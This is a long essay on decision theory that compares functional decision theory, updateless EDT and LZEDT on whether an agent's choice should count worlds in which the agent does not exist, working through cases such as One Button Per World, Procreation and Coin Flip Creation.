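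MacDermott and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the choice of a single act with updating. An agent updates when its probabilities reflect what it has seen, and this is separate from what it varies. In equation (4), the agent varies one act and does not update.

If we adopt both footnotes, replacing the act with a policy and the intervention with conditioning, FDT tells the agent to maximize

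E[*V* | my decision function has this policy].

This is the formula for UEDT, with the policy understood as a mathematical fact. So the 2017 paper allows a version of FDT that is hard to tell apart from UEDT.

### What is "FDT" a name for?

Even close colleagues of Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about what FDT includes. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) records a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their FDT paper, and two philosophers at the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of the philosophers, Joe Carlsmith, had been treating FDT as roughly an updateless form of CDT.

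Abram Demski of MIRI replied that FDT is a framework for a whole style of decision theory and "may or may not be updateless". Demski said an updating version is basically Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. Bensinger thought this was too broad, and said FDT was meant to be updateless and to have agents identify with their algorithms, but to stay neutral on whether they should use counterfactuals or conditional probabilities. The paper used counterfactuals because they seemed easier to explain to philosophers, and Bensinger thought it failed to make the neutrality clear. Soares, quoted by Bensinger, reports trying to keep the formalism general enough to include Dai's preferred approach of conditioning on logical facts, though the paper did not emphasize this.

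Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, separated three questions: whether you are an algorithm or a physical object, whether you should reason evidentially or causally, and whether you should update. Garrabrant saw FDT as mostly an answer to the first. Demski suggested that the first question has three possible answers: you might think of yourself as controlling one physical instance, a single act in all your instances, or your policy. Equation (4) fits the second answer, and footnote 7 fits the third.

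The paper supports Bensinger about updating, since its verdict in Transparent Newcomb depends on leaving out the observation. It supports the claim of neutrality less strongly, because footnote 9 allows conditioning but every worked example uses *do*. On the narrow reading, FDT is equation (4) with policies in place of acts, which makes it a rival to UEDT. On Bensinger's reading, FDT is a family of theories that could include a version of UEDT in which the agent identifies with its algorithm.

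### Logical induction

Any version of FDT needs probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent has not yet proved or disproved. In 2016, MIRI researchers introduced *logical induction*, a method for producing these probabilities. It works like a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why these probabilities do not yet lead to a satisfactory decision theory.

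One obstacle is that an agent gets no evidence about acts it never takes. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It takes whichever amount the market forecasts will turn out better. A rich trader bets heavily that things will go badly if the agent takes the $10. This pushes the forecast for $10 below the one for $5, so the agent takes the $5. The bet is then void because its condition was false, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bet in the next round. The agent may go on taking $5 forever. In the discussion of the post, readers noted that an agent that reasons by proof can avoid this trap. Logical induction is meant for harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove what its acts would lead to.

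We could make the agent act at random occasionally to gather evidence about every option. It would soon learn to take the $10. But random acts can be disastrous, and they mislead the agent when someone is predicting it. Suppose a predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, and the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5. This is Newcomb's problem again. The predictor cannot foresee the random acts, so its forecast is the same whichever amount the agent takes when acting at random. The agent learns that taking the $10 always pays $5 more, so it takes the $10 almost every time. The predictor expects this, and the agent misses the large reward.

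Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason why correct counterfactuals seem easy to write down for someone else's problem. We are outside the problem and have defined it as a function of the agent, so we can put in a different agent and see what happens. The agent itself can't observe that function. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether correct counterfactuals exist at all, and add that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the mystery.

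The other obstacle concerns updatelessness. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows the value of a hidden bit and a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take $10 when the bit is 1 and $5 when it is 0. But once the agent knows that the bit is 1, it can't control what it would have done otherwise, and if it knows that the bit is 0, it can't get the reward, so it takes $10 in both cases. An ordinary updateless agent would choose its policy using its prior. A logical inductor has no suitable prior to use, and nobody had a general way to make it disregard what it had computed. Equation (4) requires an agent to disregard what it has computed whenever its observation is the result of a calculation.

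### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids logical counterfactuals. Its agents, like Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, predict their own actions as well as their inputs. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and universes with shorter descriptions get more prior weight. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description can cover both. The prior therefore favors universes in which similar agents behave alike.

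When such an agent considers cooperating with its twin, it shifts probability to universes in which it cooperates. The twin probably cooperates in those universes too, so the agent cooperates. The agent is uncertain which policy it is running, and each act is compatible with some of its hypotheses, so it does not have to suppose anything impossible. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, they converge to behavior in which each does approximately the best it can, given its own beliefs about the others and about how similar they are to itself. They also construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe.

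This gives a precise account of much of FDT's treatment of copies, but Meulemans and colleagues describe the reasoning as evidential, and their agents update on what they observe. If such an agent saw the million in Transparent Newcomb, it would have no evidential reason to leave the $1,000. We could try to remove the update and have the agent choose its policy using the prior. The result would be closer to UEDT than to equation (4), because the agent would still condition on its behavior.

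### Is FDT too vague to assess?

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argues that FDT is so incomplete that it gives almost no advice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor presumably runs an algorithm similar but not identical to yours. If your algorithm returns "one box", FDT requires working out what the predictor's algorithm would have returned in the impossible case where yours returned "two boxes". According to the essay, there seems to be no fact that could settle this. There may also be no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running, the essay adds.

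The essay considers an obvious repair, which turns FDT into UEDT. The repair compares how much money you would *expect* to have on learning that your algorithm returns "one box" with how much you would expect on learning that it returns "two boxes". Suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that your algorithm one-boxes would be evidence that you lack the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one box. FDT is supposed to recommend two, because the gene does not depend on your decision function. The essay also considers counting only what your output indicates about other *algorithms*, but argues that this brings the unwanted correlation back, because an algorithm might test people for some bodily condition and act on the result.

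Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has a similar problem, because a deterministic agent can only do one thing, so a follower of CDT also has to imagine acts that it cannot perform. The essay answers with Schwarz's point that, to consider taking one box, we can imagine a world in which your decision function returns "one box". That world need not be contradictory, since it could be one where your brain was in a slightly different state and you reasoned differently. This answer is harder to apply to FDT because, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out, imagining a different function in the agent's head does not change what the predictor concluded about the original one.

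The complaint should not extend to exact copies, and the essay makes an exception for a predictor that runs an exact simulation. In that case, FDT needs only the fact that one function cannot give two answers to the same input. Soares and Levinstein describe subjunctive dependence this way, as a relation between implementations of the same function. This is enough for FDT to recommend cooperating with an exact copy in the twin prisoner's dilemma. But if a predictor uses a rough model of the agent, or a twin is merely similar, FDT's advice depends on a graph that someone has drawn by intuition.

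A more modest theory could give definite advice in some of these cases. An agent could start with what CDT recommends and depart from it only if it had good evidence that another process computes the same function as its own decision-making, at least for the choice at hand. It could look for such evidence by comparing code or searching for inputs on which the two processes disagree. This would not require a general theory of impossible worlds. But two agents in the same situation could then get different advice if one was better at recognizing its copies.

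## What does it mean for a decision theory to ignore that the agent exists?

A decision theory ignores the agent's existence if it gives weight to worlds that contain no instance of the agent, even though the agent knows that it exists. The agent leaves out the fact that it exists when it compares its options, just as an updateless agent in Transparent Newcomb leaves out the fact that the box is full.

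This idea comes from work on agents as abstract programs. The claim that FDT ignores existence is mostly an inference from its formula.

### Logical zombies

Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically like a person but has no conscious experience. Benja Fallenstein adapted the term. A *logical zombie*, or l-zombie, is a program that would compute a person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. If a program has to run to be conscious, a logical zombie has no experiences. There is still a fact about what it would do if it ran, including that it would say "I think, therefore I am", just as a sum has an answer even if nobody works it out.

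Fallenstein asks whether people should still conclude that they exist, given that their counterparts in programs that nobody runs would reason in the same way. If everyone follows the rule of drawing this conclusion, it is true whenever somebody actually draws it. The rule goes wrong only in the programs that nobody runs, which is usually harmless because nothing happens as a result.

The exception is a world where the program never runs but someone predicts what it would do and acts on the prediction. The program's output then has real effects, so a rule of ignoring such worlds can lead to worse outcomes. Fallenstein therefore holds that you may believe you exist and draw conclusions about the physical world from that, but you should choose by updateless reasoning, which doesn't use that belief.

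### LZEDT

EDT faces the problem of naturalized induction because it has to decide whether each possible world contains the agent. Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* proposes another use for logical zombies. It adds one to each world model to represent the agent, so that the answer is always "yes". The zombie is non-physical, or at least causally separate from the rest of the world, so adding it doesn't change the atoms. The agent pretends to be certain that it is this zombie, and then applies EDT. Oesterheld calls the result LZEDT, the l-zombie variant of EDT.

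In the earlier example, five worlds each had a probability of 1/5, and only worlds 4 and 5 contained an agent observing *o*. If every world also contains a logical zombie that receives *o* as its input, P(*o* | world) is 1 in all five, so Bayes' rule leaves each world at 1/5. The observation rules out no worlds, so nobody has to decide which patterns of cells are agents.

The logical zombie has no physical effects, so LZEDT evaluates its acts purely as evidence. If it presses a button, physical agents who reason similarly probably press theirs. In One Button Per Agent, where both agents exist, LZEDT therefore advises against pressing, as EDT does. Oesterheld points out that the same approach fails for CDT, because an entity that causes nothing would be indifferent between all its acts.

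Oesterheld presents the logical zombie as a useful fiction. LZEDT does not imply that you are secretly a logical zombie, or that unreal worlds matter morally. Oesterheld is unsure whether to accept the theory. It could be seen as a very bad bridge, since it identifies your algorithm with something fictional instead of the brain or computer that runs it. Oesterheld wonders whether it is more reasonable to keep ordinary EDT and adopt a generous bridge, on which anything that could be you counts as you.

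### What "updateless about its own existence" means

An agent can be updateless about most things and still use the fact that it exists. Oesterheld's example is "son of EDT", the theory that an EDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself. The EDT agent rewrites itself so that it won't update on later observations, but it chooses the new design using everything it knows at the time, including that it exists. By then it already assigns zero probability to worlds that contain no instance of it. Its successor inherits those probabilities, whereas an LZEDT agent never rules these worlds out.

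We can write the difference in symbols. Let *X* be the statement that the world contains an instance of the agent. An agent that ignores its later observations but uses its existence maximizes

E[*V* | *X*, policy].

An agent that is updateless about its own existence maximizes

E[*V* | policy],

using a prior that gives some probability to worlds where *X* is false. "Policy" here has to mean something that can be true in a world without the agent, such as a fact about which outputs a program gives for which inputs.

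Ignoring one's own existence is more radical than taking a side in the dispute between halfers and thirders. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defines an anthropic update rule as a rule for what to believe about the world given that *you* observe something. A halfer gives no extra weight to extra observers but can still rule out a world that contains none, whereas an agent that ignores its own existence continues to treat that world as possible.

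Ignoring its own existence usually has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose half of its prior probability is on worlds of bare rock. Nothing in those worlds varies with the agent's choice, so they add the same amount to the value of every option. If the agent rules them out because it exists, the remaining worlds double in probability, and so do the differences in value between options. The ranking stays the same, as long as the choice is not evidence about whether the agent exists. Oesterheld makes a similar point about LZEDT, which may think it likely that the world contains no agents but does not try to improve such worlds, because it can't significantly influence them.

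Ignoring the agent's existence can change a decision theory's advice when a world without the agent contains something whose behavior depends on what the agent's program would return. This might be a predictor that has worked out what the program would do, or another agent that resembles the first but does not count as an instance of it.

### Does FDT ignore existence?

Neither Oesterheld's post nor the FDT paper says that FDT is updateless about the agent's existence. The post comes closest in its last paragraph, where Oesterheld considers how a causal theory might use logical zombies after all. One could redefine causation so that the logical zombie "logically causes" the choices of the physical agents that run its program. Oesterheld understood that most people at MIRI preferred a theory of this kind. This fairly describes FDT, though the post does not name it.

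The rest of the case is an inference from equation (4), under which the agent sets the output of its decision function and works out what would change. The equation doesn't require anything to run the function. A mathematical function has an output in every world, even if nobody computes it there. For example, 6288 + 1048 is still 7336 in a world without calculators. So if some process in a world depends on the function's output, the agent must take that world into account, whether or not the agent exists in it.

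Two passages in the paper fit this reading. In one, Yudkowsky and Soares give the reasoning of an FDT agent looking at two full boxes. The agent describes its procedure for responding to a full box as "(maybe) implemented by my body". If the procedure returned "take both", the agent would probably have seen an empty box, and its brain would never have run that procedure. So the agent works out what the procedure should return without assuming that anything runs it.

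The other passage concerns the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the paper's version, the lesion determines which of two decision functions the agent runs, and the agent can't tell which one it is running. Smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent with the lesion. That agent's function calculates the gain from smoking as *p* × $1,000, where *p* is the probability that the function "is actually the procedure controlling her action". If *p* is 0.3, the gain is $300. If the function calculated the gain on the assumption that it was running, the result would be the full $1,000.

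But the agent has a body throughout both examples, and the only uncertainty is over which procedure controls it. Applying the same reasoning to a world that never contained the agent is a further step. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their talk of agents implementing a logical object is only meant to simplify the exposition, and that they are agnostic about what computations are. The paper therefore does not claim that you are really a function that exists whether or not anything runs it.

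The inference also depends on the probabilities *P* that the agent starts with. If *P* gives zero probability to worlds without the agent, equation (4) will ignore those worlds too. The best reason to give them nonzero probability is that an agent learns that it exists through experience, as it learns other facts about the physical world. An FDT agent uses experience to choose which variable to set, and does not change *P*. A defender of FDT could make an exception for existence, but would need to explain why. The inference is plausible, but the paper does not commit FDT to it.

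### A version of FDT with the rule added

*Operationalizing FDT*, an attempt to state the theory more exactly, gives a problem about betting as its reason for assuming that FDT makes no anthropic update.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter tosses a coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She can't remember any earlier waking. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can accept a bet that pays her $1 if the coin landed tails and costs her $*x* if it landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $*x*, because she would win twice on tails. She should therefore accept if *x* is less than 2.

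When she wakes, the thirder's rule gives tails a probability of 2/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she follows EDT, she also treats accepting now as accepting at every waking, so she would win $2 on tails. Accepting is then worth 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $*x*, and she accepts whenever *x* is less than 4. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. FDT also credits one decision with the actions of several instances, so *Operationalizing FDT* expects the same double-counting there.

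To fix this, the post drops the anthropic update, using a rule it calls "L-zombie anthropics". It describes the rule as a philosophically suspicious patch borrowed from EDT. So it adds the rule to FDT without deriving it from the theory.

The betting problem does not require a rule this strong. Beauty exists whichever way the coin lands. She can avoid the double counting by giving no extra weight to the world with two wakings, and she could still rule out worlds in which she never wakes.

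Without the patch, the version of FDT in *Operationalizing FDT* would in some problems use the fact that the agent exists. Under this version, an agent that imagines a different output forgets only the facts that depend on that output. In Parfit's hitchhiker, whether the traveler reaches town depends on whether the traveler's algorithm pays, so the traveler forgets being in town and pays the driver. But in One Button Per World, the choice doesn't affect which world is real, so the agent would not forget that it exists. An agent can therefore follow something recognizable as FDT, and pay the driver, while still updating on its own existence.

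### Doubting that you exist

*Decision Theory but also Ghosts* instead has the agent really doubt its existence. It defines a "ghost" as something that has experiences but is not physically real, such as a character in a story or the version of you that a predictor imagines. The post argues that you can't prove you are not a ghost, because a ghost of you would accept the same proof and be wrong.

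Suppose you see the million in Transparent Newcomb. You might be a ghost in the predictor's forecast, and if so, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the real box. Even CDT can then recommend leaving the $1,000. Neal made the same argument about conscious simulations, but the post extends it to crude predictions. When a commenter objected to the assumption that ghosts are conscious, the author replied that ghosts only need to *believe* they have experiences.

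The post offers ghosts as a replacement for FDT's logical counterfactuals, so it is not evidence of how FDT itself treats existence. An FDT agent could be certain that it exists and still give weight to worlds where it doesn't. The approach also doesn't solve the bridge problem. Another commenter observed that a rock contains no ghost of you and a detailed simulation does, and asked at what point between the two even the faintest ghost disappears.

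### One Button Per World again

In One Button Per World, pressing changes utility by +1 if world 1 is real and by −50 if world 2 is. When the agent in world 2 is not an instance of you, EDT recommends pressing, with an expected gain of +1.

Oesterheld says that LZEDT never presses, because world 2 could be real as far as the logical zombie can tell. This holds even if world 2 very obviously contains nothing that implements LZEDT. Oesterheld does not give probabilities, and the calculation below is not in that post or the FDT paper.

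Let the two worlds be equally likely. Let *q* be how much more likely the agent in world 2 is to press if your function returns "press" than if it returns "don't press". If her probability of pressing would be 70% in one case and 10% in the other, *q* is 0.6. For an agent that ignores its existence, the value of pressing compared with not pressing is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) × *q* = 0.5 − 25*q*.

This is positive only if *q* is below 0.02. If the two agents always act alike, *q* is 1 and pressing is worth −24.5, as if the agent in world 2 were an instance of you. If *q* is 0.6, pressing is worth −14.5. If she acts independently of you, *q* is zero and pressing is worth +0.5. This is half of what a follower of EDT expects, because world 1 keeps its prior probability of 1/2, but the advice is still to press.

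So an LZEDT agent may press, even though it ignores its own existence, if the agents are not closely correlated or if world 2 was very unlikely to begin with. If world 2 has a prior probability of *w*, pressing is worth (1 − *w*) − 50*wq*. Even when *q* is 1, this is positive if *w* is below 1/51, or about 2%.

The threshold for *q* is 2%, the same as for *c*, the probability that the agent in world 2 is an instance of you, because both thresholds come from the payoffs of 1 and −50. But *q* concerns what someone would do rather than who counts as you. If we read *q* as a correlation, we could at least try to estimate it by watching how similar agents behave.

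### Correlation or dependence?

In LZEDT, *q* is a correlation: how much learning that your function returns "press" should raise your estimate of the probability that the other agent presses. In FDT, *q* is subjunctive dependence: how the other agent's behavior would change if your function's output were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green calculator in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colors do not depend on each other the way the calculators' answers to the same sum do.

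LZEDT and FDT can disagree even though both ignore your existence. Suppose the agent in world 2 runs a much cruder program than yours, which neither computes your decision function nor models it, but you suspect that many kinds of minds like pressing buttons. If you learned that your function returns "press", you would take this as evidence that the liking is widespread, and raise your probability that she presses from 20% to 50%. Under LZEDT, *q* is therefore 0.3 and pressing is worth −7, so you should not press. Under FDT, *q* is zero because her behavior does not depend on your function, so pressing is worth +0.5 and you should press.

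The evidential version of FDT in footnote 9 of the paper would agree with LZEDT here, because it conditions on the function's output. If the other agent's program is a near copy of yours, *q* under FDT depends on how much of her program would change along with yours, which may be hard to determine.

### Two readings of UEDT

To use UEDT's formula, E[*V* | policy], the agent has to suppose it has a certain policy, such as pressing whenever it sees a button. But "my policy is to press" can mean two things.

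"I am disposed to press" can mean that I exist and am disposed to press. Conditioning on this rules out every world where I don't exist, so on this reading, UEDT has updated on existence before it compares any policies. In One Button Per World, it rules out world 2 and recommends pressing, with an expected gain of +1. It still gives the updateless answer in Transparent Newcomb, where the agent exists whether the box is full or empty.

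Alternatively, it can mean that a certain program returns "press" when its input is the sight of a button, which can be true whether or not anyone runs the program. Dai favored this reading in a comment on *Naturalized induction*, explaining that the original updateless theory was meant as a variant of EDT in which the "action" is that "this source code implements this policy". On this reading, UEDT keeps world 2 at its prior probability and values pressing at 0.5 − 25*q*. It ignores existence just as FDT is supposed to, so this difference between the theories disappears.

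Conditioning on "*if* I exist, I press" is a possible compromise, but it distorts the probabilities of worlds where you don't exist. It keeps those worlds because the statement is automatically true in them. Suppose you think there is only a 10% chance that you would press in world 1. Conditioning on "if I exist, I press" removes nine-tenths of world 1's probability and none of world 2's, so world 2 rises from 50% to about 91%. Conditioning on "if I exist, I don't press" raises it only to about 53%. Pressing would look like evidence that you are not real, just because you had not expected to press. Conditioning on a fact about a program avoids this distortion if the fact is independent of which world is real.

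Dai also asked what LZEDT added to updateless decision theory. Oesterheld replied that Dai's theory left its counterfactuals to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", whereas LZEDT seemed easy to specify. LZEDT also scores single acts instead of whole policies, and it does update on mathematical facts. None of these differences affects One Button Per World, where the agent makes only one observation and has nothing to calculate beforehand.

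Assuming that FDT's *P* gives world 2 a probability of 1/2, the table shows how each theory applies to the cruder agent in world 2, where the correlation is 0.3 and there is no subjunctive dependence.

| Theory | Uses the fact that the agent exists? | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | yes | +1 |
| Son of EDT | yes | +1 |
| UEDT, policy of an existing agent | yes | +1 |
| UEDT, policy as a fact about a program | no | −7 |
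| LZEDT | no | −7 |
| FDT | no | +0.5 |

Like the theories that use the agent's existence, FDT recommends pressing here, because it treats the two agents as independent. If the agent in world 2 were running a close enough copy of your program, FDT would instead give the same recommendation as LZEDT.

The formula for UEDT doesn't determine which reading is correct. The standard problems don't either, because the agent exists in every outcome they describe. UEDT differs from FDT over existence only if the policy is read as belonging to an existing agent, and that agent still needs a phenomenological bridge to rule out world 2.

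## Should a choice count worlds in which the chooser was never created?

In One Button Per World, your choice has no bearing on whether you exist. Critics of FDT have also devised problems in which an agent's existence, or what kind of agent it is, is correlated with how it chooses. In one of them, an agent that doesn't update on its own existence knowingly accepts a worse life.

### Procreation

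Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Procreation, in which you are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, but you would much rather exist miserably than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well have had none, and you would not exist. So FDT recommends having children. Schwarz objects that FDT agents have much worse lives in this case than CDT agents, who stay childless.

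Schwarz gives no numbers. Suppose that a life without children is worth 100 to you, a life with them is worth 70, and never existing is worth 0. Let *r* be the prior probability that your father ran the same decision function as you, and suppose that a father who ran some other function would have had you anyway. An agent that ignores its own existence makes this comparison:

- If the function returns "have children", the agent exists whichever function its father ran, and gets 70.
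- If the function returns "don't", the agent exists only if its father ran a different function. This is worth (1 − *r*) × 100.

The agent has children if *r* is more than 0.3. At *r* = 0.5, for example, having them is worth 70 and not having them is worth 50.

An agent that has updated on its existence knows that its father had a child. It gets 100 if it stays childless and 70 if it doesn't, so it stays childless. A follower of EDT would add that staying childless shows that the father cannot have run the same function. But learning this does not make an agent that already exists worse off. The reasoning fails only if *r* is exactly 1, because then a living agent that decides against children is a contradiction.

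Procreation has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb, with the agent's life in place of the million dollars it can already see. This makes it a different test from One Button Per World. The agent in *Operationalizing FDT* forgets only the facts that depend on its output, so in One Button Per World it remembers that it exists. In Procreation, its existence may depend on its output, so it has children when *r* is above 0.3. UEDT recommends the same choice only if we read a policy as a fact about a program.

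### Which agents do better?

*Defending Functional Decision Theory* accepts that FDT agents have worse lives in Procreation but argues that the comparison is unfair because the father follows FDT whatever theory his child follows. An FDT agent's existence therefore depends on what FDT recommends, while a CDT agent can take its existence for granted. The father could just as easily follow CDT, in which case FDT agents would be happily childless and CDT agents would almost certainly not exist.

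For a fairer test, the post has the father follow the same decision procedure as you. FDT agents still have children and live miserably, while CDT agents decide against children and so probably never exist. The post concludes that FDT wins. A critic's reply, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, rejects judging the theories by these outcomes. The critic argues that if someone rigs the world so that rational agents get worse payoffs, being rational will sometimes leave an agent worse off. By that standard, neither the misery of FDT agents nor the absence of CDT agents would settle who was rational.

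The score also depends on whom we count. Let *r* be 0.5 in the fairer version. All the agents whose function returns "have children" exist, and each gets 70. Only half of the agents whose function returns "don't" ever exist, but each of those gets 100. If we count the missing half as zeros, the averages are 70 and 50. If we count only agents who exist, they are 70 and 100. In the comments on the original post, Schwarz said he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. They do better on the first average, but it includes people who were never born, and the two sides disagree about whether to count them.

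One reader of the defence objected that you already exist when you choose, so you can't be uncertain about that. The author replied that if you exist, and you are sure to decide as your father did, then you will have children. This is correct when *r* is 1, but then, as the author conceded, you have nothing to decide.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that no FDT agent could ever face the problem. On this argument, your father had children because his own existence depended on that choice, and the same was true of his father and earlier ancestors. The first ancestor had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and nobody after him would exist. Schwarz answered that the case only makes it *likely* that your father reasoned as you do. The regress also assumes that the first ancestor knows he is the first. If he has the same evidence about his father that you have about yours, his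 decision function gets the same input as yours and returns the same answer, so he has children too.

### Coin Flip Creation

Johannes Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) tries to find a problem that EDT gets right and every causal or logical theory gets wrong. In the problem, Omega (the usual name in this literature for a flawless or nearly flawless predictor) offers you the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and tells you that it created you. When it created you, it tossed a coin. If the coin came up heads, Omega made you an agent that would take one box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it came up tails, Omega made you an agent that would take both, and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega did this. It might have given you a particular decision theory or added one fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

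EDT recommends taking one box, because doing so proves that the coin landed heads. Treutlein expected logical decision theories to recommend taking both boxes. The coin doesn't run any decision algorithm, and Omega fills the box according to the coin, so neither the toss nor the box's contents depend on what your function returns. If you keep the probability of heads at one half, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Declining to update doesn't seem to help, because you didn't exist before the toss and so couldn't have chosen a policy then.

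In a second version, Omega tosses the coin and creates you as before, but then simulates your decision and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Treutlein thought that an updateless theory would probably now recommend taking one box, and found it confusing that the advice should change when the correlation between choices and payoffs had not. A defender of FDT would say that the simulation now computes your decision function, as in Newcomb's original problem. But this argument is less persuasive than usual, because the coin has already fixed what the simulation will do.

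Treutlein was unsure how an updateless agent would reason, but two commenters thought it would take one box even in the first version. One, who had spent years expressing updateless decision theory in logical formulas, pointed out that the agent can prove from the setup that if it takes one box, the money is there. That is enough for the theory to recommend one-boxing. The other argued that the agent's choice determines which world it lives in. If its algorithm takes one box, Omega would not have installed it after tails, so a different agent lives in the tails world. Both thought that an agent that cared equally about whoever Omega created would be indifferent, or nearly so.

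We can check this by calculating the expected winnings, with a fair coin.

| How the agent reasons | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| My choice is evidence about the coin (EDT) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| My choice has no bearing on the coin, and I exist either way | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| My choice settles which world I exist in, and I care only about my own money | $500,000 | $500 |
| My choice settles which world I exist in, and I care equally about whoever Omega creates | $500,500 | $500,500 |

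In the last row, somebody gets $1,000,000 after heads and somebody gets $1,000 after tails, whatever the agent does. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) likewise finds that whether agents are selfish or altruistic toward one another changes what they should do in problems about who and where they are.

The third row doesn't take the agent's existence into account, since it includes a world without the agent. Doing so would double both figures, because the agent has a 50% chance of existing whichever choice it makes, so taking one box would still be better. This problem therefore tests whether the agent should regard its choice as settling which world it exists in, rather than whether it should ignore that it exists, which is what Procreation tests. *Naturalized induction* leaves open what LZEDT would do here. The table suggests that this is because a logical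 zombie is present in both worlds and the theory doesn't specify whose money it should want.

Treutlein concluded more broadly from the replies that if updateless agents ask where an agent with their output could exist, they may end up following ordinary conditional probabilities, which would make their theory the same as updateless EDT. Treutlein thought this would be a relief, since updateless EDT seems easier to formalize.

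### Does Omega leave the agent a choice?

Another commenter doubted that the million could be credited to any decision theory. In the commenter's example, three gurus teach CDT, EDT and a logical theory respectively. Omega creates three children after heads and three after tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child. When the children grow up and face the boxes, the heads children take one box and the tails children take both, whatever their guru taught them. The EDT guru's tails child, for example, intends to take one box but inexplicably takes both.

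Treutlein replied that Omega could also have fixed which arguments the children would find convincing. The tails child would then sincerely reject EDT and never notice any constraint. Physics also determines everyone's decisions in every problem, including Newcomb's, but people still have to deliberate because they don't know what they will decide.

In a 2022 rebuttal, a critic argued that Coin Flip Creation is not a decision problem because its description already contains the answer. If the coin lands heads, Omega makes you take one box, and you no longer follow FDT even if you otherwise would have. If it lands tails, you take both boxes and get $1,000, which is better than the $0 you would get by leaving that money behind. In Newcomb's problem, it makes sense to ask which decision procedure you would like to have, because the predictor responds to it. Here the coin flip determines your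 procedure, so the critic rejected both versions of the problem. In the discussion that followed, a reader noted that this is a stronger constraint than ordinary determinism. A deterministic agent can still change its mind when it hears a good argument, but Omega's creatures are certain to ignore any argument against their assigned choice. The critic thought they might still count as agents if Omega gave them a decision theory that happened to produce that choice.

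The rebuttal goes too far if it means that someone facing the boxes has nothing to think about, since that person doesn't know how the coin landed and still has to choose. But the rebuttal is right that the problem can't show which theory makes people richer, because half of Omega's creatures get the million even if everyone is converted to EDT, or to CDT. In Procreation, by contrast, changing what the function returns changes who is born and how well they live.

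### Fallenstein's argument for ignoring existence

Fallenstein's case for ignoring one's own existence begins with *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying only costs you $100. An agent that expected to meet Omega tomorrow would rewrite itself today to pay.

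Now suppose that the toss happened long before there were people, and that Omega would have made the sky green if it had gone the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to rewrite themselves. In 2010, Fallenstein concluded from this that you should refuse to pay.

Fallenstein later rejected this conclusion. If the coin had landed the other way, nobody would have grown up under a blue sky, and you, with your memories of one, would be a "logical zombie", a program that nobody ever ran. But Omega could still work out whether that program would pay if asked, and use the answer to decide whether to reward the people living under the green sky. If the program reasons, "I am conscious, so I exist, so the sky was never green", and refuses, those people lose the reward. You can't avoid this by letting only real people reason that way, because the real and unreal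 versions of you follow the same reasoning. Fallenstein therefore concluded that you should pay.

This argument shows that a rule of updating on your own existence would have led to a worse outcome if the coin had landed differently. It persuades only someone who already thinks that outcome matters once you know how the coin landed.

Fallenstein's other argument, which does not rely on this, is that updating leads to absurd choices when a choice affects whether the agent making it exists. In the example, Omega wakes you in the distant future and hands you a button that will harm you if you press it. Omega explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, you would have woken without a button.

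Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,000, pressing harms you by 1, Omega is right 99% of the time, and the two fates were equally likely beforehand. If you take your having the button as evidence, pressing makes it 99% likely that humanity survived, for an expected value of 990 − 1 = 989, while not pressing makes it only 1% likely, for an expected value of 10. You would therefore press, as if harming yourself could save humanity. If you instead judge each policy from the prior, humanity survives half the time either way, which is worth 500. You also receive the button half the time either way, so a policy of pressing loses 0.5 and you should not press.

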